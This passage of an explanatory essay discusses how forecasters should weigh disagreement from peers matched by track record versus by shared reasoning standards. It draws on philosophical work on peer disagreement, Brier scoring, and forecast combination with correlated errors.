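# How forecasters should update on disagreement with peers who share their record but not their reasoning

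## What makes two forecasters peers?

Peer disagreement is disagreement between people who, as far as either can tell, are equally well placed to answer the question they disagree about. Ancient sceptics used such disputes as a reason to suspend judgement, but according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disagreement* (2018), philosophers as a group began to study the problem in rigorous detail only in this century. They ask whether each side should change its view on learning of the other's.

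The problem is unusually clear in forecasting because forecasters state their opinions as numbers, which anyone can later compare with what happened. Two forecasters can therefore learn that they are equally accurate while each still thinks the other uses the wrong method.

### Probabilities, odds and scores

A probability forecast assigns a number between 0 and 1 to an event that will either happen or not. For example, a forecaster might put the probability that a current ceasefire will collapse within a year at 0.2, or 20%. Odds express the same forecast as a ratio, p/(1−p), where p is the probability. A forecast of 20% means odds of 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, or one to four, and 60% means odds of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, or three to two. Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the odds, so they are −1.39 for 20%, 0 for 50% and 0.41 for 60%.

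Converting probabilities to log-odds is useful because evidence multiplies odds. If a discovery is three times as likely when the ceasefire is going to collapse as when it isn't, then by Bayes' rule it triples the odds of collapse, whatever they were before, which adds 1.10 to the log-odds. Percentage points are a poor measure of how much someone has changed her mind. Going from 50% to 51% raises the odds by about 4%, while going from 1% to 2% doubles them.

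Once the year is over, the usual way to score the forecast is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier published in a weather journal in 1950. It is the squared gap between the forecast f and the outcome o (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), averaged over N questions:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (f − o)²

Lower is better. The University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* has a small worked example. A forecaster gives a 75% chance of snow on one day and 92% on the next, and it snows on both. Her squared errors are (0.75 − 1)² = 0.0625 and (0.92 − 1)² = 0.0064, and the average is 0.034. Had the second day stayed dry, its error would have been 0.92² = 0.846 and the average 0.454, a good deal worse than the 0.25 that anyone can get by answering 50% to everything. (Brier's own version adds up the errors for "snow" and "no snow" separately, so it runs from 0 to 2 and gives exactly double these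 figures. Anyone comparing published scores has to check which scale they are on.)

Squaring the error rewards forecasters for reporting the probabilities they believe. A forecaster who believes 60% can expect a score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 if she says so, and 0.33 if she says 90%. In *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret*, Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds report a score of 0.086 for superforecasters, generalists with top accuracy in earlier geopolitical tournaments. That score is adjusted for question difficulty and comes from ForecastBench, a benchmark that the Forecasting Research Institute runs mainly to test AI systems. A forecaster who gave 71% to every event that happened and 29% to every event that didn't would score about the same.

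Calibration is narrower than accuracy and means the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Van Gelder (2015), in *Brier score composition*, checks it by sorting forecasts into bins and comparing each bin's average probability with how often the events happened. In his example, the probabilities in the 70s for "No Change" by Australia's central bank averaged 70.67%, so with good calibration the bank should have made no change on roughly 71% of those occasions.

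A well-calibrated forecaster can still be nearly useless. Suppose it rains on 30% of days. Someone who says 30% every morning has perfect calibration and a Brier score of 0.21. Her colleague says 70% on a third of mornings and 10% on the rest, and it rains on 70% and 10% of those days respectively. He is also perfectly calibrated, but his Brier score is better, at 0.13, because he can tell wet days from dry ones. The 30% figure is a base rate, the share of comparable cases in which the event occurs, and van Gelder uses "resolution" for the extra skill of departing from it in the right places.

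A forecaster's track record is how well her forecasts scored on questions that have resolved. Two records are comparable only if the questions were the same or about equally hard, since anyone can score well on easy questions.

### Two meanings of "peer"

Philosophers borrowed the term "epistemic peer" from Gary Gutting, who applied it to people alike in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Under Kelly's stricter definition in *The Epistemic Significance of Disagreement* (2006), two people are peers on a question if and only if they are equally familiar with the evidence and arguments that bear on it and equal in general virtues such as intelligence, thoughtfulness and freedom from bias. He allows that the standard for "equal" is loose, as when we call two people the same height.

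Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, uses "peer" in a different sense, which he admits is nonstandard. In his sense, you count a friend as a peer on a claim if you think you would each be equally likely to be mistaken if you disagreed about it. Intelligence and diligence matter only so far as they affect that likelihood. He argues that if you expect your friend to be the one in error whenever you differ on a claim, it would be odd to call her your peer on it, however clever and well-informed she is.

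Someone can meet either Kelly's or Elga's definition of a peer without meeting the other. Elga's example is Ann and Beth, two friends at opposite ends of the political spectrum who disagree about abortion. Ann may regard Beth as just as thoughtful, quick-witted and well-informed as she is, which roughly satisfies Kelly's definition. But they have talked about souls, about withholding treatment from terminally ill infants and about the place of rights in ethics, and Ann thinks Beth got most of it wrong. So Ann doesn't expect Beth to be right about abortion if they disagree, and Beth is not her peer in Elga's sense. Worsnip (2014), in *Disagreement about Disagreement?*, makes the general point that a very intelligent person can still be unreliable, for instance because they are in the grip of an ideology or defend extreme positions for fun.

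Two people can also pass Elga's test while failing Kelly's. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists eight factors that affect how likely someone is to answer a question correctly, including ability, evidence, background knowledge, time spent and bias. Two people can differ on several of these and still be equally likely to answer correctly, because one has better evidence and the other uses hers better.

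Elga's test concerns the cases in which two people disagree, and these may be unlike the rest. Suppose I am very confident that the planet is warming, and I think my friend Taylor is as likely as I am to judge the matter correctly. I might still think that if Taylor denied it, there would be a 95% chance that she was wrong. The encyclopedia calls Taylor a "likelihood peer" but not a "conditional peer". Janice and Danny, by contrast, have done mathematics homework together for years. When their answers have differed, each has been right 40% of the time, and both have been wrong the other 20%. Danny can therefore regard Janice as a conditional peer too.

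For forecasters this catch is less of a worry than it looks. If two people have answered the same questions, then wherever they gave the same probability they also got the same score. An equal total therefore means that they did equally well, on average, on the questions where they differed. (It doesn't follow that they did equally well on every kind of question.)

Two forecasters are peers by record if their scored accuracy matches, and peers by standards if they weigh evidence the same way. *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007) describes two meteorologists who are peers in both senses. They trained together, study the same data, know the same models, and have long records of past predictions with equal Brier scores. One arrives at a 55% chance of rain tomorrow and the other at 45%. Real forecasters are seldom so alike, and more often they are peers in only one sense.

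Elga counts two people as peers if they are equally likely to be right about the question at hand. An equal record is evidence of this, but can't guarantee that it holds for the next question. On Kelly's definition, two equally intelligent, equally informed people can be peers even if they weigh the evidence quite differently. Seminar's *Persistent disagreement* comes closer to requiring shared standards, since it defines peers as having the same training and background assumptions as well as the same evidence and reasoning abilities.

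It is hard to decide who the peers are when standards differ. *What does determining that a disagreement is not a “peer disagreement” mean?*, a paper in the *South African Journal of Philosophy*, argues that you can assess an opponent's capacity to know something only if the two of you already agree on what counts as justification. Resolved forecasts offer a partial way out, because each side's forecasts can be checked against what happened, such as whether a ceasefire held, rather than judged by the other side's standards.

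Conciliation means moving one's own probability toward that of a peer who disagrees. Its strongest form, the equal weight view, is usually taken to mean that one peer at 70% and another at 30% should both end at 50% if they have no other opinions to go on. Steadfastness means keeping one's own probability unchanged, or nearly unchanged, after a peer disagrees. Kelly defends steadfastness for people who have scrutinised the evidence thoroughly. He argues that the mere fact that a peer strongly disagrees does not tend to make it less rational for such people to go on believing as they did.

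The two camps are closer than their labels suggest. As Worsnip observes, nearly everyone in both accepts that some disagreements with an apparent peer call for a real change of mind and that others call for little or none. They argue mostly about which disagreements belong in each group.

### Ada, Ben and Cora

Take the ceasefire again. Three forecasters each work out a probability that it will collapse within a year, before hearing what the others think.

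Ada says 20%, working from base rates. She listed comparable ceasefires, found that about one in five broke down in the first year, and has seen no good reason to stray far from that rate.

Ben says 60%. He is Ada's peer by record, because they have forecast the same large set of questions over the years and have equal Brier scores. But Ben relies on causal models. He asks who commands the fighters, who pays them and what each side gains by waiting, and he traces how the truce would fail. Ada thinks stories like this are easy to make up, while Ben thinks her list of wars lumps together conflicts that have nothing in common.

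Cora also says 60%. She is Ada's peer by standards, because she too starts from base rates, distrusts the same kinds of story and demands the same kind of evidence before she departs from the list. But only a handful of her forecasts have resolved, too few to judge her by.

Which of the two should move Ada more, and how far?

Going from 20% to 60% multiplies the odds by six, so to move that far on evidence alone, Ada would need to learn something six times as likely before a collapse as before a quiet year. She also can't expect the ceasefire's outcome to settle who judged better. If it collapses, her squared error is 0.64 and theirs is 0.16; if it holds, hers is 0.04 and theirs is 0.36. But a collapse would favour 60% over 20% by only three to one, and a quiet year would favour 20% over 60% by two to one. Either result is weak evidence about who judges better, so it takes many questions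 to tell two forecasters apart.

Cora poses the same problem. Ada might guess that Ben and Cora are each about as reliable as she is. Worsnip distinguishes such an estimate from its resilience, meaning how well it would stand up to new evidence. An estimate can rest on an extensive record or on almost nothing. Ada's estimate of Ben would hold up if he had a bad month, but two bad forecasts might be enough to change her estimate of Cora. Cora may still be excellent, since a poorly supported estimate isn't the same as a low one.

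### Where a disagreement comes from

Two forecasters can end up with different numbers for three quite different reasons, and Christensen has an example of each.

Two forecasters may disagree because they have different information. Your friend thinks it moderately likely that you had cereal for breakfast, while you vividly remember eating bacon and eggs. You have evidence your friend lacks, but neither of you has reasoned badly.

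Peers may have different standards. Two doctors examine the same patient and read the same records and literature. Only two theories would explain the symptoms. Theory A is simpler, and theory B fits the data a little better. One doctor puts A at 65% and B at 35%, and the other has the figures reversed. After talking it through, they see that the first cares more about simplicity and the second more about fit.

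Peers may also disagree because someone has made a slip. Two friends split a restaurant bill in their heads, as they have done many times with equal success, and one gets $43 a share while the other gets $45. They are applying the same arithmetic to the same bill, so at least one of them has miscalculated. A slip doesn't show that either is worse at arithmetic in general, just as, in Kelly's comparison, two chess players of equal skill don't always draw.

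Ben may have arrived at 60% because he knows something about the fighters' pay that Ada doesn't, or because he gives his causal story more weight than she would. Or one of them may have made a mistake, Ben by leaving a step out of his model or Ada by miscounting her list.

Cora's 60% is more puzzling, because she weighs evidence as Ada does. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that people who start from the same prior probabilities, update them by Bayes' rule and have common knowledge of one another's opinions cannot disagree. Kelly points out that sharing a prior amounts to agreeing in advance on what any piece of evidence would show, which is about as far as shared standards can go. If Ada and Cora were that close, they could differ only because one had information the other lacked or because someone had made a mistake. But real forecasters share standards more loosely than that. Two people who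 both rely on base rates can still use different lists of past ceasefires, and Cora's may include only those without foreign monitors.

Ada can sort out some of this by talking to them. If she and Ben share what they know and check each other's work, any difference in information should shrink, and they have a fair chance of catching an ordinary slip. If she is still at 20% and he is still at 60% after that, they are probably in the position of the two doctors.

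## Should accuracy or shared standards decide whose disagreement counts?

Ada and Ben may still disagree after talking the ceasefire through. His forecasts have been as accurate as hers, but she thinks his method is bad. She should move some way toward his forecast if accuracy decides whose disagreement counts, but if shared standards decide it, she can more or less ignore him and should worry about Cora instead.

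### Why favouring yourself takes evidence

Elga uses a horse race to argue that accuracy should decide. Before you and a friend watch the race, you think that if you disagree about the winner, each of you is equally likely to be mistaken. You then become confident that Horse A won, and she becomes just as confident that Horse B did. Elga thinks it would be unreasonable for you to be 70% confident that you're right, because the disagreement alone would then have given you evidence that you judge races better than she does.

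This confidence looks less reasonable over many races. If you could reasonably be 70% sure each time that you were right and your friend was wrong, then after a hundred separate disagreements you could be more than 99.99% sure that you had been right more often than your friend, without learning the result of any race. Elga compares this to testing your colour vision by looking at walls and using only your own colour vision to check whether you saw their colours correctly.

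He endorses the equal weight view. When you find out that an advisor disagrees, your probability that you are right should equal the probability you would have given beforehand to being right in a disagreement of that kind. Here "beforehand" means without relying on your detailed reasoning about the disputed question or whatever you know of hers, not necessarily earlier in time. The kind of disagreement includes its circumstances. If you know that your friend can't think straight in hot weather, and you would have expected her to be the one who is wrong in 80% of your hot-weather disagreements, then you should be 80% confident that you are right when you disagree on a hot day.

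The equal weight view gives equal weight only to people you already counted as equals, and it doesn't always mean taking an average. Christensen gives an example in *Disagreement, Question-Begging and Epistemic Self-Criticism* where averaging would be perverse. You are 92% confident of something, after lowering your confidence a little because you know you make mistakes, and you learn that an equally good friend reached 91% in much the same way. That should raise your confidence above 92%, because it suggests you haven't made a mistake this time. Jehle and Fitelson show in *What Is the “Equal Weight View”?* (2009) that several obvious ways of making "equal weight" precise don't work.

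One rival view lets you give your own opinion extra weight because it is yours. Another, the right-reasons view, lets whoever read the evidence correctly keep their opinion. Elga answers both with the same example, in which you and a friend judge a long series of races. Even if you are the better judge, comparing your verdicts with your friend's gives you no evidence that you are.

The argument is stronger for forecasters because, unlike the people in his example, they eventually learn the outcome. Suppose that on some past questions Ada said 20% and Ben said 60%. If Ada trusts her own number, she expects the event to happen in one case out of five, which would give her a Brier score of 0.16 and Ben 0.32. But if their scores on all such questions came out equal, the events must have happened 40% of the time, because two different forecasts score equally well only when the actual frequency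 is halfway between them. If Ada sticks to 20% the next time they disagree this way, she is predicting that she will beat Ben on a kind of question where they have done equally well.

(Ada can be perfectly calibrated and still be in this position. Her 20% forecasts may come true 20% of the time overall, while the ones that Ben puts at 60% come true more often and the others less often. And an equal total score doesn't guarantee an equal score on this particular split, so she would have to look.)

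The horse race example applies to Cora too, but only if Ada has some reason to count her as an equal. Elga says he has no substantive answer to how one should judge an advisor's abilities, which he calls a huge and domain-specific matter. Ada can judge Ben by his scores, but she has little to go on with Cora except that they reason alike and that this way of reasoning has worked tolerably well for Ada. That is a reason to listen to Cora, but it treats shared standards as evidence of accuracy. If Ada's own record were terrible, their similarity would be a reason to discount Cora.

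### Setting the disputed reasoning aside

Both camps accept that your response to a disagreement should depend on how good a judge you think the other person is. According to Christensen, they disagree about whether you may use your own reasoning about the disputed question to decide that. Under his Independence principle, you must assess the other person's opinion without relying on the reasoning behind your own. Otherwise, even a layman could dismiss a roomful of experts, however reliable they generally are, by reasoning that his claim is true and they deny it, so they must be wrong.

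This means Ada can't argue that Ben must be wrong because only one ceasefire in five breaks down. She also can't use her general complaint that causal stories are easy to make up, since that is part of why she stayed close to the base rate. In many philosophical disputes, giving up this much would leave both sides with almost nothing to judge each other by, but Ada still has Ben's scores. Christensen's two diners have a similar record, because they have checked their past disagreements with a calculator and found that each was right equally often. Brier scores give forecasters the same kind of check, but more slowly and with much more noise.

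Independence barely restricts Ada when she assesses Cora. She can set aside her own list and count and still think that someone who starts from base rates is likely to be sound. But she can't use that belief to rank Cora above Ben, because she and Ben disagree about the merits of base rates.

Kelly objects that people who conciliate in this way throw away their evidence. In one of his cases, which Christensen adapts, two peers look at the same evidence, which supports a probability of 20%. One arrives at 20% and the other at 80%. On the equal weight view, both should move to 50%. Kelly finds it implausible that they should have to move equally far when only one of them made a mistake. In a second case, the evidence again supports 20%, but the peers start at 70% and 90% and settle on 80%. Kelly doubts that learning each other's estimates could be enough to make 80% reasonable.

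Christensen agrees that they haven't. He thinks conciliation is the right response to one piece of evidence, a peer's disagreement, and shouldn't be expected to repair every earlier error as well. The peer who started at 20% is different because she read the evidence correctly, then met further evidence that happened to be misleading. It isn't irrational to respect misleading evidence when you can't tell that it is misleading.

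Kelly has a good reply. The peers' two opinions point in opposite directions with equal force, so they should cancel, leaving the original evidence to pull the answer well below 50%. Christensen accepts this for a bystander. If she reads the evidence as supporting 20%, one peer agrees with her and the other doesn't, so she should end up below 50%. But the peer who said 20% can't count her own opinion as further support for 20%, because the other peer's opinion serves as a check on it. Christensen compares this to a drug trial in which he has a 50% chance of having taken a pill that ruins people's algebra. That chance is a reason for him to doubt his answer to an algebra problem, but not for anyone else to doubt theirs.

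This seems right, and it applies to Ada. Her list of ceasefires is evidence, but her conclusion of 20% doesn't give her any more. Kelly's second case is still a warning to forecasters that if Ada and Ben have both overlooked something, averaging their forecasts won't help them find it.

### People as thermometers

If two thermometers have been equally accurate and now disagree, owning one of them gives you no reason to trust it over the other. In *On Treating Oneself and Others as Thermometers*, White (2009) asks whether people should regard their own opinions this way, as a third party would. If so, it seems you can't reasonably trust your convictions over someone else's without some prior reason to think you are more likely to be right. White suspects, on probabilistic grounds, that the problem is less serious than it looks.

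Enoch (2010), in *Not just a truthometer*, argues that we can't and shouldn't see ourselves as mere devices with some probability of tracking the truth. One of his worries, as Worsnip describes it, is that conciliatory views ask people to step outside their own perspective. Unlike a thermometer, Ada has to decide what to make of Ben, and she has only her own beliefs to do it with. Enoch therefore thinks the right response depends on how well justified those background beliefs are, and that there is very little to say about peer disagreement in general. Worsnip answers that the problem arises even within a person's own perspective. If Ada thinks that Ben is very reliable but badly wrong, her own opinions already fit together poorly.

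Roush (2009), in *Second guessing*, argues that treating both parties as thermometers doesn't commit you to giving their views equal weight, and that principles of rationality can't settle what to do without further substantive information. *Instrumentalism and Higher Order Defeat* argues that treating your reasoning strictly as an instrument can't coherently explain why you should lose confidence when you are rationally unsure what rationality requires. Ada can largely avoid that difficulty, because she needs to know how well Ben's method works but not whether it is the rational one.

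Anyone who keeps a Brier score already treats herself as a thermometer, an instrument whose accuracy can be measured, at least on the questions she scores. Comparing her score with Ben's gives Ada the kind of substantive information Roush asks for. Enoch's objection still holds in one respect, because the scores cover past questions and Ada has to judge whether this ceasefire is similar enough to those cases.

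Cora is more like a thermometer that nobody has tested much. In an example Worsnip adapts from White, you know that you are right 90% of the time on some kind of yes-or-no question. Your friend is right 85%, 90% or 95% of the time, and you have no idea which. If your errors are independent, the chance that the two of you disagree is 22%, 18% or 14% respectively. Disagreement is therefore evidence that she is at the lower end, and your estimate of her reliability falls from 90% to about 89.3%.

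Worsnip takes this to show that a disagreement can count against the person whose record you know less well. It can, but that doesn't mean you should favour yourself on the question in hand. The chance that you would be right and she would be wrong was 0.9 × 0.1, and the chance of the reverse was 0.1 × 0.9, so you are equally likely to be right this time. White limits the effect to your opinion of the other person's reliability. If this is the right model for Cora, her thin record isn't in itself a reason to dismiss her view about the ceasefire, although repeated disagreements would lower Ada's opinion of Cora's reliability much faster than her opinion of Ben's.

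### Can both answers be rational?

So far it may have seemed that either Ada or Ben must have misread the evidence. That assumes what philosophers call uniqueness, the claim that any body of evidence makes exactly one degree of confidence in a proposition rational. Permissivists deny uniqueness, and Schoenfield (2014) defends their view in *Permission to Believe*.

She borrows an example from Gideon Rosen, in which palaeontologists who have read the same papers disagree about what killed the dinosaurs. Some of them may be irrational, but it seems odd to insist that some of them must be. She rejects the objection that they don't share all their evidence because they have lived different lives. If differences that small could matter, she replies, we could no longer say that a palaeontologist has more relevant evidence about dinosaurs than a philosopher does. Uniqueness also implies that there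 is some exact number of black ravens, perhaps 28, that you must see before it is rational to believe that all ravens are black. It is hard to see how any general principle of good reasoning could produce such a number.

Most forecasters would grant the point about ravens. Nobody thinks the evidence on a ceasefire supports 20% but rules out 21%. Showing that the same evidence permits both 20% and 60%, a sixfold difference in odds, takes a much stronger argument. The dinosaur example is closer to what a permissivist needs.

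Opponents of permissivism object that it makes belief arbitrary. If the evidence permits you both to believe something and to deny it, you could skip studying the evidence and take a pill that gives you one belief or the other at random. Schoenfield replies that people have epistemic standards, which are ways of forming opinions from evidence that they take to lead to the truth. If the pill doesn't change your standards, it may give you a belief that conflicts with them. If it does change them, you would have standards that you now consider less reliable, so in either case you would rather look at the evidence.

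Schoenfield admits that any reason you give for preferring your own standards will depend on those standards, but says that believers in uniqueness are no better off when they defend theirs. Simpson (2017), in *Permissivism and the Arbitrariness Objection*, thinks her answer doesn't solve the arbitrariness problem, and develops an alternative that also relies on standards.

Schoenfield applies this to people who discover that they hold their religious beliefs only because of where they grew up. She argues that if the evidence permits both theism and atheism, they needn't become less confident, because they would have had a rational belief either way. She accepts that you should lose confidence if, leaving your reasoning aside, there is a significant chance that your belief is irrational. She doesn't accept that you should do so if there is a significant chance that it is false, because that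 principle would require you to lose confidence in every permissive case, whatever had caused your belief.

She treats disagreement as a separate question, but Ada might apply the argument to Ben. Ben's 60% and Ada's 20% are each rational by the forecaster's own standards, but Ada's standards seem to her more likely to lead to the truth. So she can respect Ben and keep her forecast at 20%.

This is a serious argument for letting shared standards decide, and it might succeed in a dispute about religion. It fails in Ada's dispute with Ben because it depends on her belief that her standards are more likely than his to lead to the truth. Perhaps she can reasonably believe that without independent support, as long as there is no independent evidence against it. But his standards have done as well as hers on a large set of resolved questions, which is independent evidence against it. Even if both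 are perfectly rational, Ada has learned something relevant to whether the ceasefire will collapse, and she should use it.

Ada needs standards to interpret the scores too, as a permissivist could point out, but she and Ben share those standards. Both accept that you test a forecast by waiting to see what happens.

Ada can't use permissivism to dismiss Cora's disagreement. They share standards, so if they also have the same evidence, one of them has probably made a mistake, and Ada can't assume it was Cora. So even if Ada were steadfast toward everyone who reasons differently, she would still have to take Cora seriously.

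### When the disagreement spreads

The equal weight view seems to have the absurd consequence that you must suspend judgement on nearly everything controversial, because clever and well-informed people disagree about all of it. Elga answers this with an exception for people like Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion. Because Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of the questions linked to abortion, she doesn't count Beth as a peer on the subject and doesn't have to give Beth's opinion equal weight.

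Elga rejects the objection that Ann is cheating and should instead treat the whole cluster of questions as one dispute, setting aside her views on all of it. If she did that, Elga argues, she would no longer have any definite opinion of Beth's judgement. You can say what you think of Jennifer Lopez leaving aside what you have read in the tabloids, but not leaving aside the fact that the Earth exists, because too much else depends on it. Knowing how good Beth is at mathematics or film criticism doesn't help Ann, since they would also dispute how far those abilities carry over to ethics.

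The exception is for deep disagreements only. Where two people share most of their outlook and differ on a few linked points, Elga thinks they may well be peers and should give each other real weight. He also accepts that if 99 people you count as peers in arithmetic get a different answer from yours, you should become extremely confident in theirs. (This supposes that they worked independently; how much a peer adds when she tends to make the same mistakes as you do is another matter.)

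Under Elga's theory, you would in practice defer most to people whose views on linked matters are similar to yours. So although he defines peers by how likely they are to be right, his position in politics and ethics is close to the view that shared standards decide whose disagreement counts.

Ada and Ben also disagree about many related questions, including which wars are comparable, whether the fighters' pay matters and how much anyone can learn from a story. Without scores, Ada would be in much the same position as Ann, with no definite view of Ben as a forecaster once she had set these disagreements aside. The scores give her one, because they show that forecasts based on causal models have done as well as hers, and she can see this without deciding whether such models are any good in principle. Ann will never have such evidence about Beth, because no event will settle whether abortion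 is permissible. Forecasters can still end up like Ann and Beth if a question is so unlike anything they have been scored on that they can't agree whether the scores are relevant.

### When may Ada discount Ben for a bad argument?

Ada still thinks Ben's argument is bad, and it would be strange if she could never take that into account. Whether she can depends on what she means by "bad".

She may mean "I reject this reasoning". But that judgement already gave her 20%, and if she also uses it to mark Ben down, she counts it twice. This is the circularity objection, which Worsnip thinks is overstated. He imagines meeting David, who seems to be a normal philosopher until he announces that disguised lizards run the US government. You would decide that David is less reliable than you had assumed, rather than move to 50%, and Worsnip sees nothing circular in that. Your opinions about lizards and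 about David no longer fit together, so you had to change at least one of them. Requiring you to keep your opinion of David fixed is no more reasonable than requiring you to keep your opinion of lizards fixed.

Whether you should revise your opinion of the other person or of the disputed question depends on what Worsnip calls net resilience. This is the difference in resilience between your estimate of your own reliability and your estimate of theirs. The difference is large with David because you have only just met him. At a dinner, by contrast, you might be 90% confident that a friend owes $21.74, while Cat, whose arithmetic has matched yours on numerous occasions, is 90% confident that he owes $22.74. You should then keep your opinion of Cat and become much less sure of your sum. Most real disagreements fall between these two cases, and in those Worsnip thinks you should revise both opinions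 a bit.

Philosophers who favour conciliation usually agree with Worsnip that you may trust David less, and Christensen notes that even their opponents typically concede cases like Cat's. Worsnip argues that the two schools converge on a view like his once each accommodates the other's best examples.

Ben is much more like Cat than like David. Ada's opinion of him rests on many scored forecasts, so one argument she dislikes shouldn't change it much. He has also been making arguments of this sort for years, and his score already includes the results. This one would be stronger evidence against him if it looked bad even compared with his usual arguments. Cora is easier to mark down. If she defended her 60% with a silly argument, Ada could fairly conclude that Cora isn't the careful base-rate forecaster Ada took her for.

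Ada might instead mean "this kind of reasoning has been shown to fail on such questions". That is a claim about results, which Ben can check and might have to accept. If his forecasts on ceasefires have been much worse than hers, and he has matched her overall record by doing better on elections, then Ada can discount his forecast here without relying on her own view of causal models. She can also discount it if she knows he made it after a night without sleep. If his model includes a commander who died in the spring, she should tell him, and he will probably change his forecast.

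In one of Christensen's cases, you have worked out your share of a restaurant bill several times, on paper and with a calculator, and you get $43 every time. Your friend seems to have been just as careful and says $45. Most people feel that you should hardly change your mind, and Ernest Sosa and Jennifer Lackey have used cases like this to argue against Independence. Christensen agrees that you may keep your answer, but his reason doesn't assume that $43 is correct. Two people who are that careful almost never get different answers, so something odd must have happened. You can be fairly sure that you aren't joking, drunk or calculating without paying attention, and you can't be as sure about her.

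You could have worked out all of this before you saw the bill, and that makes it a good test for Ada. Could she have given her reason for discounting Ben before either of them had thought about this ceasefire? "He does badly on ceasefires" passes. "His story about the fighters' pay is unconvincing" doesn't. (She can't borrow the diner's near-certainty either, since nobody can check a forecast about a war with a calculator.)

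She can turn the first complaint into the second by noting, before a question resolves, whenever one of Ben's arguments strikes her as especially bad. After enough questions, she can compare how he scored relative to her on the marked questions and on the rest. If he did worse on the marked ones, her impression of his arguments helps predict his accuracy, and she can give his forecast less weight the next time an argument seems that bad. If he didn't, she should stop counting that impression against him. Elga describes a similar case in arithmetic, where two friends regularly find each other's answers insane and each has had to admit defeat about half the time. He thinks that the next time this happens, each should regard the other as just as likely to be right.

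## Is a peer who reasons differently worth more than one who reasons alike?

Suppose Cora is just as accurate as Ada and Ben. Does it matter to Ada that Ben reasons differently from her and Cora doesn't?

Statisticians have worked on a version of this question since Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers. They used each set's past errors to set its weight, and found that the combined forecast could have a smaller mean squared error than either set alone. The size of the improvement depends on how correlated the errors are, meaning how strongly the two forecasters tend to be wrong on the same questions and in the same direction.

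### The best weight for a peer

Suppose that the best possible use of the evidence on the ceasefire would give one particular probability. Nobody knows this best available forecast, and each forecaster's number is a noisy estimate of it. Measured in log-odds, Ada's error is e₁ and her peer's is e₂. Both errors average zero over many questions. Their standard deviations, s₁ and s₂, measure their typical size, and r is the correlation between the two errors. If r is 1, the errors rise and fall together exactly, and if r is 0, neither is any guide to the other.

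If Ada puts weight w on her own forecast and 1 − w on her peer's, the error of the combination is w·e₁ + (1 − w)·e₂. Its variance, which is its average squared size, is

w²·s₁² + (1 − w)²·s₂² + 2w(1 − w)·r·s₁·s₂

To find the weight that makes this as small as possible, take the derivative with respect to w and set it to zero. The result is the Bates and Granger weight:

w = (s₂² − r·s₁·s₂) / (s₁² + s₂² − 2r·s₁·s₂)

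When the two forecasters are equally accurate, both standard deviations equal s. The numerator of w becomes s²(1 − r) and the denominator becomes 2s²(1 − r), so w is one half whatever r is. The average then has variance s²(1 + r)/2.

So if Ben and Cora are both as accurate as Ada, she should move equally far toward either of them. Halfway between −1.39 and 0.41 in log-odds is −0.49, or 38%. (Averaging the percentages gives 40%, and which scale to use is a separate question.) But she gains more from averaging with the peer whose errors are less correlated with hers. Suppose her errors have a correlation of 0.8 with Cora's, because they work from similar lists of wars, and 0.2 with Ben's. Averaging with Cora leaves 90% of Ada's original error variance, and averaging with Ben leaves 60%.

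Consulting more people like Cora wouldn't help Ada much. The average of n equally accurate forecasters, each pair with correlation r, has variance s²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n, which never falls below r·s². Averaging Ada's forecast with those of 99 people like Cora would still leave 80% of her original variance, so she would do better to consult Ben alone.

Ada doesn't know whether Cora is as accurate as she is, and when their errors are correlated, a small difference in accuracy matters a lot. The table gives the best weights for three cases, and the variance with equal weights as a share of Ada's own variance.

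| Peer's typical error | Best weight on Cora (r = 0.8) | Even split with Cora leaves | Best weight on Ben (r = 0.2) | Even split with Ben leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% smaller than Ada's | 100% | 73% | 64% | 49% |
| Same as Ada's | 50% | 90% | 50% | 60% |
| 25% larger than Ada's | 0% | 114% | 36% | 77% |

Cora's weight falls to zero, even though she is only a little less accurate than Ada, because with these numbers her error equals Ada's error plus some unrelated noise. Ada can therefore learn nothing from Cora's forecast that isn't already in her own. If Cora were even less accurate, her best weight would be negative, and Ada should move slightly away from Cora's forecast. Ben could be 25% less accurate than Ada and still be well worth consulting, because most of his error is unrelated to hers.

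Cora's thin record therefore reduces her influence more than it would reduce Ben's, though not necessarily to zero. If Ada thought Cora's errors were equally likely to be 25% larger or 20% smaller than her own, the best single weight for Cora would be about 39%.

### What the size of the gap reveals

Ada can also learn from how far apart the forecasts are. The difference between two equally accurate forecasts has variance 2s²(1 − r). Suppose s is 1, a fairly large error. (If the best available forecast were 38%, about two-thirds of Ada's forecasts would fall between 18% and 62%.) The standard deviation of the difference is then 0.63 between Ada and Cora and 1.26 between Ada and Ben.

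The gap between 20% and 60% is 1.79 in log-odds, which is 2.8 standard deviations of the difference between Ada's and Cora's forecasts, and 1.4 of the difference between Ada's and Ben's. If the errors follow a bell curve, Ada should be at least this far from Cora on about one question in 200, and from Ben on about one in six.

She should therefore suspect that something unusual has happened between her and Cora. Suppose that on one question in twenty, someone makes a slip or knows a fact the other doesn't, and that a quarter of those cases produce a gap this wide. By Bayes' rule, the chance that this is such a case rises from 5% to about 74% for Cora, but only to about 8% for Ben. These inputs are invented, and the figures depend heavily on them. If s were 1.5, for example, the gap with Cora would be only 1.9 standard deviations. But a gap of any given size is more surprising between people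 whose errors are more correlated.

Ada should therefore respond to them differently. Disagreeing with Ben by this much is ordinary, and if they have already compared notes, she can simply average their forecasts. With Cora, she should first look for the mistake or the missing fact, because averaging without looking would keep half of the resulting error. Cora may have left out every ceasefire with foreign monitors, or Ada may have counted one war twice.

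If they look hard and find nothing, Ada should consider a third explanation, that she and Cora are less alike than she thought. She can check this before any outcomes are known. Two people whose errors are this size and have a correlation of 0.8 would seldom disagree by this much, so if she and Cora keep doing so, either the correlation is lower or the errors are larger than she supposed.

### How well can anyone know the correlation?

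All these weights depend on r, which Ada has to estimate, and a small mistake in her estimate can change them a lot when r is high. Suppose each peer's errors are 25% larger than hers. If Ada puts r at 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 for Cora, the formula gives Cora a weight of 15%, zero or minus 40%. For Ben, values of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all give weights between 34% and 38%.

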